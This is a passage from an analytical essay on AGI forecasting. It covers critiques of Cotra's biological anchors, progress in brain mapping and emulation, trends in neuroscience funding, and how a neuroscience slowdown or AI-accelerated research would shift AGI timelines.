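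Yudkowsky is probably right about that, so the brain's figure is not a minimum. Carlsmith claimed only that a certain amount of computing is enough with the right software, not that it is necessary. Yudkowsky's point about knowledge applies to the software condition. Cotra answers that training will find the software, but then the forecast depends on how much training that takes, which cannot be worked out from the brain's speed. According to *Bio Anchors*, a summary of the dispute by the blogger Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky thought the right figure for training lay somewhere between the computation in a childhood and that in the whole of evolution. That range, from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹, spans 17 factors of ten, which would take 34 years to cover if computing grew tenfold every two years.

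Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique was aimed at assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made. He said she had estimated when building AI by brute force would become affordable, and had not predicted that anyone would build it that way at 2020 levels of knowledge. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the method as a way to set limits on the date, while agreeing with most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out.

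Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence in his dialogue. If researchers will predictably find a method that needs less computation than brute force, a median of 2050 is too late. If researchers' ignorance could instead make AI require far more computation than the brain comparison suggests, 2050 isn't a safe upper limit either. This is a good argument against using 2050 as a best guess, but a weaker one against the looser conclusion that Karnofsky cared about most, that transformative AI is likely this century. Someone who expects AI to take centuries still has to explain why even enormous amounts of training would fail.

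Karnofsky conceded that the method's forecasts might instead be too early. A developer with enough computing power still has to arrange for a model to practise a task like scientific research a huge number of times, and that could be very difficult.

### Why 2050 now looks late

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's February 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, found that she had been close on spending and the price of chips. But she had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while the estimate from Epoch AI's data was 3.0 times. Partly because training runs also became longer, effective computing grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that Alexander says the model had assumed.

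The assumption about algorithms rested largely on one study of image recognition, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than that because researchers can't yet work directly on a transformative model, as they can on a benchmark. This was reasonable, but later evidence points to faster progress than the study found. The transformer's growing advantage over older networks suggests that gains are larger on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

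Alexander reports that Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model in 2023 to allow for AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median forecast to 2043. In 2025, John Crox replaced the old figures in Davidson's version with better ones from Epoch AI, and the median moved to 2030. The inputs behind this 13-year change have nothing to do with the brain. Alexander's evidence for 2030 is that it matches what people in the field now expect, which does not show that the date is correct, because they may be wrong too.

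He also found that the choice of anchors hardly mattered. Keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date as the full mixture, because the very high and very low anchors cancel out. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that this doesn't defend the method. Nematodes account for most of the evolution anchor, and their number is irrelevant to how people became intelligent. If a method produces one meaningless estimate, a sensible-looking average is no reason to trust its other estimates. This is fair criticism of the evolution anchor, but the neural-network anchors don't depend on nematode numbers.

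The two essays also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new methods have arrived. Since 2024, models have improved by reasoning at length before they answer, and GPT-5 used only two or three times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. *Contra Alexander* considers this exactly the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind, but Alexander thinks it is too small. The reasoning models are still transformers that need vast amounts of training, so Cotra was right to expect progress from scaling up deep learning, though Yudkowsky was right that her dates were probably too late.

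### The anchors and the models of 2026

Training GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over 900 times the plain lifetime figure of 10²⁴. But the anchors assume 2020 methods, so a fair comparison has to adjust Astra's figure upward for six years of better methods. The result depends heavily on how fast those methods improved.

| Assumed yearly gain in efficiency | Astra's training in 2020 terms |
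|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra's assumption) | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 3-fold (the figure in Alexander's review) | 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 6-fold (a higher recent estimate) | 4 × 10³¹ FLOP |

With a threefold gain, Astra is well above the median of the lifetime anchor but below that of the short-horizon anchor. A sixfold gain puts it above both medians, but the genome anchor is still about 70 times higher, the medium-horizon anchor 700 times higher and the evolution anchor more than two billion times higher.

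Leading models can nevertheless finish day-long software tasks and prove major theorems. For abilities like these, the genome, medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors all look too high. Cotra's horizon is easy to confuse with METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person. Cotra's is the length of experience needed during training to judge whether a change to the model helps. Models seem to have learned to do day-long tasks mostly by training on much shorter ones, such as predicting the next word. Cotra had named this as one way the short-horizon anchor could prove right.

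Brain size has been a poor guide to the abilities of AI models. Cotra noted in 2020 that her framework implied the models of the time should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. GPT-3 could write passable essays, which no mouse can do, but it could not navigate a physical space.

A reader of Cotra's update offered one explanation. An animal can get more experience only by living longer or taking in more each second, so brains may have evolved to be larger than they would need to be if experience were easier to get. An AI developer can use a smaller network and train it on more data. But the Chinchilla results that prompted this comment also imply that a network should be trained on about 20 tokens per weight. A model with 3 × 10¹⁴ weights would then need 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, over 250 times Cotra's estimate of 22 trillion examples. The results therefore suggest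 both that a brain-sized model may be unnecessary and that training one would take much more computation than she estimated.

The higher anchors could still be right as estimates for transformative AI. In Cotra's account, such AI would raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%, and nothing like that has happened. The plain lifetime figure looks too low, because several models have exceeded it, using better methods than she assumed, without having that effect.

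The comparison also can't show whether AI needs more computing or a new idea to gain the abilities it still lacks, such as lasting memory. If a model trained with 10³⁵ operations still lacked one of these abilities, a supporter of the anchors could conclude that the requirement is closer to the 10⁴¹ estimated for evolution, while a neuroscientist could conclude that engineers are missing something the brain does.

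## Brain emulation and the pace of neuroscience

The biological anchors need only one rough number from brain science. Whole brain emulation, or running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer, needs much more, including a map of the brain's wiring and measurements of how its cells behave. It is the only route to AGI that requires brain data. In 2011, Allen and Greaves doubted that emulation would succeed by 2045.

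Nobody has yet produced a brain emulation that the field accepts, even of a worm with 302 neurons, although biologists published its wiring in 1986. Mapping has become much cheaper since then, largely because software now does most of the tracing. Measuring what living neurons do is harder. Neuroscientists are collecting data faster than ever, despite cuts to a major US programme, but there is little sign that they are explaining it any faster.

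### What an emulation requires

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the right outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes as the original. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the memory or report that it was missing.

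The first step is to map the wiring. Researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting connectome shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses, but very little about the molecules that determine how strongly each synapse acts.

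Researchers also have to measure how the parts behave, which they can do only in a living brain. Electrodes can pick up individual impulses, but usually from a few thousand neurons at most. Microscopes can follow up to a million neurons that light up when active, but mostly too slowly to tell one impulse from the next. Zanichelli and colleagues found no recording that captured 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

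The last step is to run the simulation, ideally in a virtual body that sends signals back to the brain. Each model neuron has at least hundreds of adjustable numbers, and nobody has the recordings to set most of them. Hardware is a lesser obstacle. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, the report's project lead, estimates that the simplest kind of model would need about 20 graphics processors for a mouse brain and 20,000 for a human one.

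### The worm: a complete map without a convincing copy

John White and colleagues spent about 15 years mapping the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, tracing its neurons with coloured pens on printed photographs. They pieced the map together from several worms and found about 5,000 chemical synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the project cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, or about $5 million in total.

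The worm's neurons also communicate in ways the map doesn't show. They release more than 300 kinds of neuropeptide, signalling molecules that can carry signals between cells that no synapse connects. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring.

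Measuring the neurons is difficult even in such a small animal, because a crawling worm twists and swings its head too fast for software to track them. The best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons for a few minutes.

The OpenWorm project has been building a digital worm since 2011. The worm can move, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, its neurons drive the body without receiving any sensory feedback. A newer model, BAAIWorm, adds this feedback and zigzags toward simulated chemicals. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons (2025) described today's digital animals as disappointing, writing that "even the worm can't really crawl."

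### From flies to people

The FlyWire project published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain in October 2024, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did the first tracing, and correcting it took 33 person-years, according to Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). In September 2026, the Janelia research campus, Google and others published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. The map covers about 166,700 neurons and took ten years, including 44 person-years of proofreading, according to *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

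Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the female fly's map into a working model in 2024, using a simple method. They gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses multiplied by one constant, which they found by trial and error. They made the strength negative for connections that inhibit their targets.

Suppose the constant is 0.25 millivolts and a neuron fires when its voltage rises by at least 7 millivolts. An impulse arriving through 40 excitatory synapses raises the voltage by 10 millivolts, so the neuron fires. If an inhibitory neuron acts through 16 synapses at the same moment, the voltage rises by only 6 millivolts and the neuron does not fire.

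When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, much as it does in real flies. So wiring alone can predict some behaviour. But most of the model brain was inactive during the test, and the model cannot learn or fly. Mineault also notes that fly brains are much alike and that wiring determines much of a fly's behaviour, whereas learning matters far more in the cortex of mammals. A method that works for flies may therefore fail for mice.

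The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue, published by the MICrONS project in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The project also recorded activity from about 75,000 neurons in the same tissue while the mouse was alive. Proofreaders have checked only a small fraction of the map. Proofreading a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, but a complex mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more.

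The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons. The costs cover mapping only.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once | Mapping cost per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | All | About 50% | $16,500 (1986 map) |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | All scanned, proofreading unfinished in 2025 | 70–80% | About $100 |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | All | About 1% | About $100 |
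| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | 1–2% | More than $1,000 |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | Almost none | – |

The zebrafish may be the best candidate for a first emulation. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva during behavioural tasks, then scanned the same animal's brain. This lets them test how well the brain's wiring predicts its activity. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

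A simulation can have as many neurons as a human brain without being close to an emulation. In 2024, a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of real speed. The team had to estimate the wiring from a brain scan of its leader, Jianfeng Feng, and the scan was far too coarse to show individual cells.

### The emulation claims of 2026

In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulation of a complete fly brain to a virtual body (The Decoder, *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*). A video showed the fly walking, grooming itself and feeding, and many people concluded that the company had uploaded a fly. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) explains that the walking and grooming came from routines already programmed into the body. The brain model,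 which was Shiu's, only switched them on and off. The foundation exists to promote brain emulation, so it had little reason to play down a real success.

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed how misleading such videos can be. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The result walked like a real fly. They concluded that realistic behaviour is no evidence of a realistic brain, and suggested that a randomly wired network would have done just as well. In the published reviews, one reviewer pointed out that they had not tested a random network, and another noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's wiring might have supplied a useful rhythm.

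After the male fly's map came out in September, hobbyists posted videos of its brain playing video games. Mineault found that most of them did not run the whole loop from sensation to movement. The maker of one, in which a fly played the rhythm game Beat Saber, acknowledged that it had been trained on a single song and made little use of what the fly saw.

Mason McGill and colleagues at Janelia made a more serious attempt in November, according to *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026). They connected each of a virtual fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that control it, and did the same for thousands of bristles and other sensors. When they prompted the fly to turn, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern like the one in living flies. Activating those neurons artificially also made it turn. This is better evidence than a realistic walk, because the researchers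 compared the model's neural activity with that of a real nervous system. But they tested only one behaviour, and an emulation would have to pass many such tests.

### How much AI has sped up brain mapping

In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to correct the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion.

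AI has since reduced the larger of these costs. PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research, was trained on thousands of verified neurons to recognize what a real neuron looks like, so it can reject implausible connections that people previously had to catch. Schons reports that it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the proofreading cost would fall to roughly $90–260 million. Better algorithms and chips have also cut the time 1,000 graphics processors would need to process a mouse brain scan, from 226 years in 2022 to one or two years by 2025.

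Other gains come from chemistry. Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue to as much as 20 times its normal size, so cheaper light microscopes can show the synapses. The non-profit E11 Bio labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins, which makes neurons easier to tell apart. Schons thinks these methods and PATHFINDER together could produce a map of a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Later in the essay, he estimates that the first map would cost in the low hundreds of millions, which fits the calculation above better.

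AI helps much less with measurements in living animals. It can find neurons in a recording and fit a model to them, but it cannot enable a microscope to image deeper into a brain. Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply across the whole process, because chemical reactions limit the speed of many steps.

### When emulations might arrive

State of Brain Emulation Report's *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the main report, suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. Schons's essay gives three to eight years for such an animal. If that succeeds, his optimistic estimates are:

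- **Mouse:** about $1 billion, in the 2030s
- **Human:** tens of billions of dollars, by the late 2040s

He adds that costs could easily be ten times higher, and that a mouse emulation could take ten years longer and a human one 20 to 50 years longer. The latest of these dates for a human emulation is close to 2100. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also says "likely a few decades away", but it describes the same report, which one of the institute's scientists helped write.

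The human date is much less certain than the insect date because it depends on a method that nobody has shown to work. Researchers do not expect to record every neuron in a mammal's brain soon, so they would have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and molecules. Schons calls this approach speculative. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would not have any particular person's memories.

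The money is uncertain too. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

### Whether neuroscience is slowing down

Funding for the BRAIN Initiative, the main US federal programme for new tools to study the brain, fell from $680 million in fiscal 2023 to $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025. The total drop equals the scheduled decline in extra money from a 2016 law, which provided $450 million in 2023 and $91 million in 2025. The law does not cover fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, so the programme now depends on its regular budget, which was about $230 million in 2025. The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025) found deep anxiety among neuroscientists about wider US cuts. But brain mapping does not rely on one funder. FlyWire also had support from the Wellcome Trust, the UK's Medical Research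 Council, Google and Amazon.

Europe's Human Brain Project set out to simulate a human brain, with a planned budget of about €1 billion. Its founding leader, Henry Markram, stopped leading it in 2015, and the project turned partly to building software and databases for other researchers. It ended in 2023, after ten years. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) blames the project's problems on an unwieldy consortium of more than 100 institutions, Markram's promises, and above all the decision to simulate details that nobody could yet measure. The project's end is therefore better evidence that its plan was bad than that progress in neuroscience is running out.

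Recording capacity is growing faster than it used to. In 2011, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording calculated that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. Zanichelli and colleagues multiply the number of neurons by the speed of recording and find a roughly 100-fold increase since 2008, which means doubling about every two and a half years. They also summarize a longer trend of fivefold growth per decade since the 1980s, which means doubling every 4.3 years.

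Even so, recording a whole mammal brain is a long way off. The largest recordings in Schons's essay track a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second. Tracking all 70 million 200 times a second would require 700 times as much capacity. If capacity keeps growing fivefold a decade, that will take about 40 years, and physical limits may stop the trend first.

The number of finished datasets in neuroscience has increased. This is a better measure of output than the number of papers, since one issue of *Nature* carried nine papers on a single fly brain. Mineault reviewed what became of the plans in *The Future of the Brain*, a 2014 book of essays by leaders of large neuroscience projects. The Allen Institute delivered the catalogues of the brain's cells and connections that it had promised. Tool builders also often reached their goals, though not always by the methods they had proposed. Turning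 discoveries into treatments is still hard.

Mineault concludes that a detailed plan with money and an organisation behind it usually works, even over decades. This supports the mapping plans more than the emulation dates, because the Allen Institute knew how to collect its data, while nobody yet knows which details an emulation needs. He also found that people are very bad at predicting exponential technologies, so Schons's dates could be much too early or much too late.

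Progress in explanatory theory is the hardest to measure and shows the least sign of speeding up. Mineault thinks the field's analysis methods are mostly similar to those of 2014. Matteo Carandini warned in the 2014 book that adding every subcellular detail to a vast simulation "is not likely to shed light on the underlying computations."

### A test on a microprocessor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether more data would be enough to explain how a system works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles. Engineers understand the chip completely, so they could check whether the methods gave the right answers. They had a perfect wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors and could record all of them at once in a simulation.

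"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing each transistor in turn from a simulated chip and checking whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. These transistors do small general jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that happened to matter in that game, but a neuroscientist might conclude that the ones needed only for Donkey Kong were specialised for it. Other methods found transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the screen, and patterns that reflected the chip's clock. None of these methods revealed how the chip processes information.

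The main criticism of the test is that a microprocessor is a poor model of a brain. Its behaviour depends mostly on the software, and the same few circuits do almost everything, whereas different parts of a brain specialise in different jobs. Neuroscientists also choose experiments to test an idea, and would not have limited themselves to three games. Jonas and Kording acknowledged that the two systems differ in many ways. The criticism is fair, and the methods do sometimes work on brains. For example, researchers have found a ring of neurons that tracks the direction a fly is facing, and its wiring helps to explain how it does so. But the test shows that someone can have complete data about a system and fail to understand it.

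The microprocessor study is more encouraging for emulation. Hobbyists had built the simulated chip by photographing a real one under a microscope and tracing its wiring, much as researchers map a brain. The simulation ran the games correctly, and the hobbyists did not need a theory of how the chip plays Donkey Kong. But they already knew exactly how a transistor behaves, while nobody knows exactly how most neurons behave.

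## How a slowdown in neuroscience would affect the date and route of AGI

Neuroscientists may go on collecting data quickly while explaining the brain slowly. The slow progress would delay AGI only if engineers need that explanation to build it. A forecaster who thinks they probably won't need it should barely change the expected date, while one who is sure they will should push the date back by nearly the whole length of the slowdown. AI's growing role in research should shorten the delay, though nobody can yet say by how much. A slowdown might matter more for safety than for timing, because developers would know less about human motives when AGI arrived.

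### AGI arrives by whichever route succeeds first

Engineers could reach AGI by extending current methods, by adding ideas from the brain, or by emulating a brain. AGI arrives when the first of these routes succeeds. Delaying one route therefore delays AGI only if that route would otherwise have succeeded first, and at most until another one succeeds.

Here is an example with invented dates. Current methods produce AGI in 2035 with probability p. Otherwise, engineers need an insight from brain research, which arrives in 2055 at the present pace of neuroscience, or in 2075 if neuroscience slows down. The slowdown delays AGI by 20 years only if engineers need the insight, so the average delay is 20 × (1 − p) years.

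| Chance that current methods are enough (p) | Average date at the present pace | Average date after a slowdown | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2037 | 2039 | 2 years |
| 0.5 | 2045 | 2055 | 10 years |
| 0.1 | 2053 | 2071 | 18 years |

The slowdown may not change the median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. If p is above 0.5, the median is 2035 with or without the slowdown, because more than half of the probability falls on that year. If p is below 0.5, the slowdown moves the median from 2055 to 2075. With p = 0.6, for example, the median stays at 2035, but the chance of still having no AGI in 2060 rises from zero to 40%. Most published forecasts give a median, so they can leave out nearly all of a slowdown's effect.

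Brain emulation could shorten the delay. If it would succeed in 2065, and only theory slows down while mapping and recording continue as planned, emulation arrives ten years before the delayed insight and the average delay halves to 10 × (1 − p). If mapping also slows down and emulation slips past 2075, the average delay is again 20 × (1 − p). A slowdown in theory alone looks more likely at present, but 2065 is a guess from the middle of a very wide range, and human emulation may never work.

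A bigger flaw in the example is the assumption that engineers must turn to neuroscience if current methods fail. They might instead invent what they need, as they invented attention. Let q be the chance that they do so by 2055 without any new finding about the brain. The average delay is then 20 × (1 − p) × (1 − q). For someone with p = 0.1 and q = 0.8, it is 3.6 years instead of 18. The delay depends as much on q as on p, though public arguments about AGI are mostly about p.

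### AI that speeds up research

The routes also affect one another. AI systems that fall short of AGI could still speed up neuroscience, or find the missing idea themselves.

The best evidence about AI's effect on research comes from Anthropic, where a METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

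The figure of two is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted that analysis too, so outsiders have to take it on trust.

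If the figure is right, AI must be speeding up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities grow through larger training runs and better methods. Suppose larger runs used to supply 40 units of growth a year and better methods 60. If the total doubles to 200 while training runs grow no faster, methods have to supply 160, or 2.7 times as much as before. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of the work, so the work has to increase by a factor of 2.7², or about seven.

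Cotra's own range is four- to ninefold. She thinks the true figure may now be around ten, because researchers who move faster also run out of easy discoveries faster. Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about twelvefold. Self-reported estimates like this can be too high, and so can estimates based on output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in code per engineer, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

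Neuroscience would probably gain less from the same help, because much of it is surgery, microscopy and waiting for animals to learn. Suppose AI multiplies neuroscientists' work tenfold from 2035. If work and experiments mattered equally, the field would move about 3.2 times as fast. If work counted for only a quarter, it would move 10^0.25, or about 1.8, times as fast. At that speed, the 20 years of research remaining at the present pace would take 11 years, and the 40 years remaining after a slowdown would take 22. The insight would arrive in about 2046 instead of 2055 without a slowdown, and in about 2057 instead of 2075 with one. The slowdown would therefore delay it by 11 years instead of 20.

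Even this calculation may be optimistic, because it matters only if current methods have stalled short of AGI, and whatever stalled them could also make AI worse at neuroscience. An AI that cannot form lasting memories, for example, would be less useful on a ten-year project. It could still do much of the tracing and data analysis, as AI already does.

AI might also raise q by finding the missing idea without brain research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of the skill this would take, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent coded and ran the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared the computing time each model used with that of the best human expert on each problem. A model that needed 20 hours of computing time to reach a score the expert reached in 40 would get a multiplier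 of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, ignoring how much computing they used, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. The models were reaching good answers sooner, but they were pulling away from the experts much more slowly. They also started with a well-chosen problem and got quick, clear feedback, neither of which is available to a researcher looking for whatever AI lacks.

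Models seem to be worse at deciding what to try. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six language models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the four fields tested but did far worse on concrete approaches. This test of originality is slightly unfair, because a proposal that nobody else had thought of would score badly, and the missing idea may be of that kind. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, also found weak research judgement, but they measured agreement with experts, which raises a similar doubt. Still, the evidence that AI can speed up a search once someone has chosen where to look is much stronger than the evidence that it can choose where to look.

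### What leading researchers think is missing

Few prominent people state a value for p. FutureSearch, which tracks dated forecasts of when AI will automate most cognitive work, notes that most famous people in AI make no specific predictions. The values below are therefore rough estimates from interviews and essays, and each speaker has a slightly different goal in mind.

| Person | Implied p | What is missing | Does it have to come from neuroscience? |
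|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | About 0.9 | Little that current work won't supply | No |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | About 0.5 | Perhaps one or two breakthroughs | No, though he thinks the brain is a useful guide |
| Yann LeCun | Low | A learned model of the physical world | No |
| Richard Sutton | Low | Continual learning from experience | No |
| Adam Marblestone | Unstated | The brain's reward functions | Possibly |

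Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he was about 90% confident of getting "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, a more demanding standard than most definitions of AGI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote a year earlier that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Both men raise money on such expectations, which is a reason to discount what they say, though their record so far is better than their financial interest might suggest.

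Hassabis said in a 2025 interview that the odds were about 50–50 that scaling up existing methods would be enough for AGI. At those odds, a slowdown in neuroscience would delay AGI by ten years on average if every missing idea had to come from studying the brain. Hassabis doesn't claim that they all must, and his company also invents methods that aren't based on neuroscience.

LeCun considers language models a dead end on the path to human-level intelligence, and left Meta to found a company that pursues an alternative. He wants systems to learn how the world works from video, then predict the results of their actions before choosing one. He is partly inspired by how quickly infants learn basic physics, but that is known from watching infants rather than recording their neurons. He also still trains his networks with backpropagation, so he and Amodei mostly disagree about which kind of deep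 learning to pursue.

Sutton sounds closer to the NeuroAI researchers. He told Patel in 2025 that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. However, he tries to get the squirrel's abilities from learning algorithms that he can test in software. Temporal-difference learning is a good precedent, since it worked before anyone connected it with dopamine. LeCun and Sutton both resemble the forecaster with a low p and a high q. Even if they are right that language models will stall, a slowdown in neuroscience would delay AGI by only a few years.

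Marblestone makes the best case that AGI needs biology, because working out how genes specify the brain's rewards could take decades. But engineers could instead find useful rewards by trial and error, or train a model on people's judgements, as developers already do for chatbots. He would need to show that these substitutes fail in ways more engineering cannot fix, which nobody has yet done.

### Current forecasts and their record

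In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) said 2047. Without that assumption, the dates would be the same or later.

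Other forecasters expect something similar within a year or two. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, a standard close to the panel's, will arrive before 2028.

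METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which even their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Either the forecasting model or the measurement may be wrong, and most of the measurement is secret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is somewhat more cautious. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He also reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, although Patel had argued in 2025 that models' inability to learn on the job was a serious obstacle.

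Forecasters' past record gives some support to the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months. Todd reports that he himself had predicted AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

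The worst forecast was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In November 2026, Claude helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. So a forecast of 2050 from AI experts is not strong evidence that a milestone is far away.

But AI has done best on tests and theorems, and forecasters who underestimated its progress there may still be right about other kinds of work. Todd notes that most of them correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment yet. The panel's milestone covers every non-physical occupation, including the parts of each job that nobody tests. Forecasters also sometimes expect too much, as they did on one benchmark described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. 80,000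 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that every group of experts had moved its dates earlier in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable.

The gap between 2027 and 2050 matters more here than either date. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 has no reason to worry that slow neuroscience will delay it, while someone who expects it in 2050 might, but only if they chose the later date because they think AGI depends on brain research. They could just as easily expect unreliable models, a shortage of computing power or government intervention to hold it back.

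### How a slowdown would change the kind of AGI

A slowdown would make the first AGI more likely to come from engineering alone. Such a system would work less like a brain, though its behaviour might still be humanlike. Language models, for example, have picked up human concepts and arguments from human writing, without human bodies or childhoods. A brain emulation would start with a person's motives as well as their knowledge. That would not necessarily make it safer, because people lie and seek power, and an emulated person could make thousands of copies of themselves.

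Some researchers hope to make AI safer by studying the brain. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Patrick Mineault and colleagues propose studying how people cope with unfamiliar situations, explore cautiously and cooperate. They suggest working out which rewards the brain learns from, and training AI partly on brain recordings so that it represents the world more as people do. The brain-prediction results give only modest encouragement for training on recordings, since doing so barely changed how brain-like a vision model was.

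Neuroscience has already helped safety research. To see what a network is representing, researchers often break its activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. This method comes from sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed in 1996 to explain the visual cortex. A slowdown in neuroscience could delay the next idea of this kind.

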